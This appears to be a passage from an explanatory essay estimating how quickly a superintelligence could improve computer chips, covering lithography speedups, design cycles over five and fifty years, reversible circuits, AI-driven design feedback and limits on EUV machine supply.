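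Computational lithography has sped up much more. Light blurs at this scale, so engineers calculate distorted masks that will print the right shapes. The calculation could take two weeks for a single mask. In 2023 Nvidia announced software that did it about 40 times faster by moving it to graphics chips, and a year later it said that AI had doubled the speed again. Most of the gain came from better hardware and programming. Cutting the calculation from two weeks to a few hours would shorten a round from four and a half months to four.

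### Five years and fifty

If a superintelligence had money, permits and the use of existing factories from its first day, and thinking took it no time, it could run about 15 rounds of design and testing in five years at today's pace, or about 40 in rushed factories. It could remove some waste from current chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need, though removing the extra transistors makes a chip less versatile. Placing memory closer to the arithmetic and lowering the voltage would bring further savings. A gain of 10 to 30 times over the B200 seems plausible in those five years, compared with less than four times at the usual pace. But a new kind of lithography, or reversible processors in large numbers, would probably not be ready.

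Fifty years is enough to reach the limit of ordinary transistors, which would take about 19 years even at the usual pace of improvement. Cutting energy use another thousandfold with reversible circuits would mean running them roughly a thousand times more slowly, so the same work would need about a thousand times as many circuits. That makes sense only if circuits become extremely cheap, through factories that build factories or through atomically precise manufacturing. Computers in fifty years might use anywhere from about 100 to 75,000 times the energy floor, depending on whether circuits become that cheap and how well designers can stop slow circuits from leaking.

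Better chips would also run more AI, which could design the next chips faster. Suppose a new generation takes 18 months to design and six months to make, test and install, and that each generation doubles the amount of AI working on the next, which halves the design time. Without the six months, the generations would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and infinitely many would fit into three years. With the six months included, the first four generations take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, so they all arrive within five years, and after that a new one comes about every six months. If AI could already design chips instantly, this feedback would save no time, because only the six months would remain.

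This example also assumes that every generation finds another doubling. New designs for the same machines can't provide these doublings for long. After that, doublings need new equipment or more factories, and more factories need more EUV machines. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. In 2022 ASML was trying to raise its output from 40 machines a year to about 60, and Hofman reports that its main difficulty was getting the suppliers to keep up.
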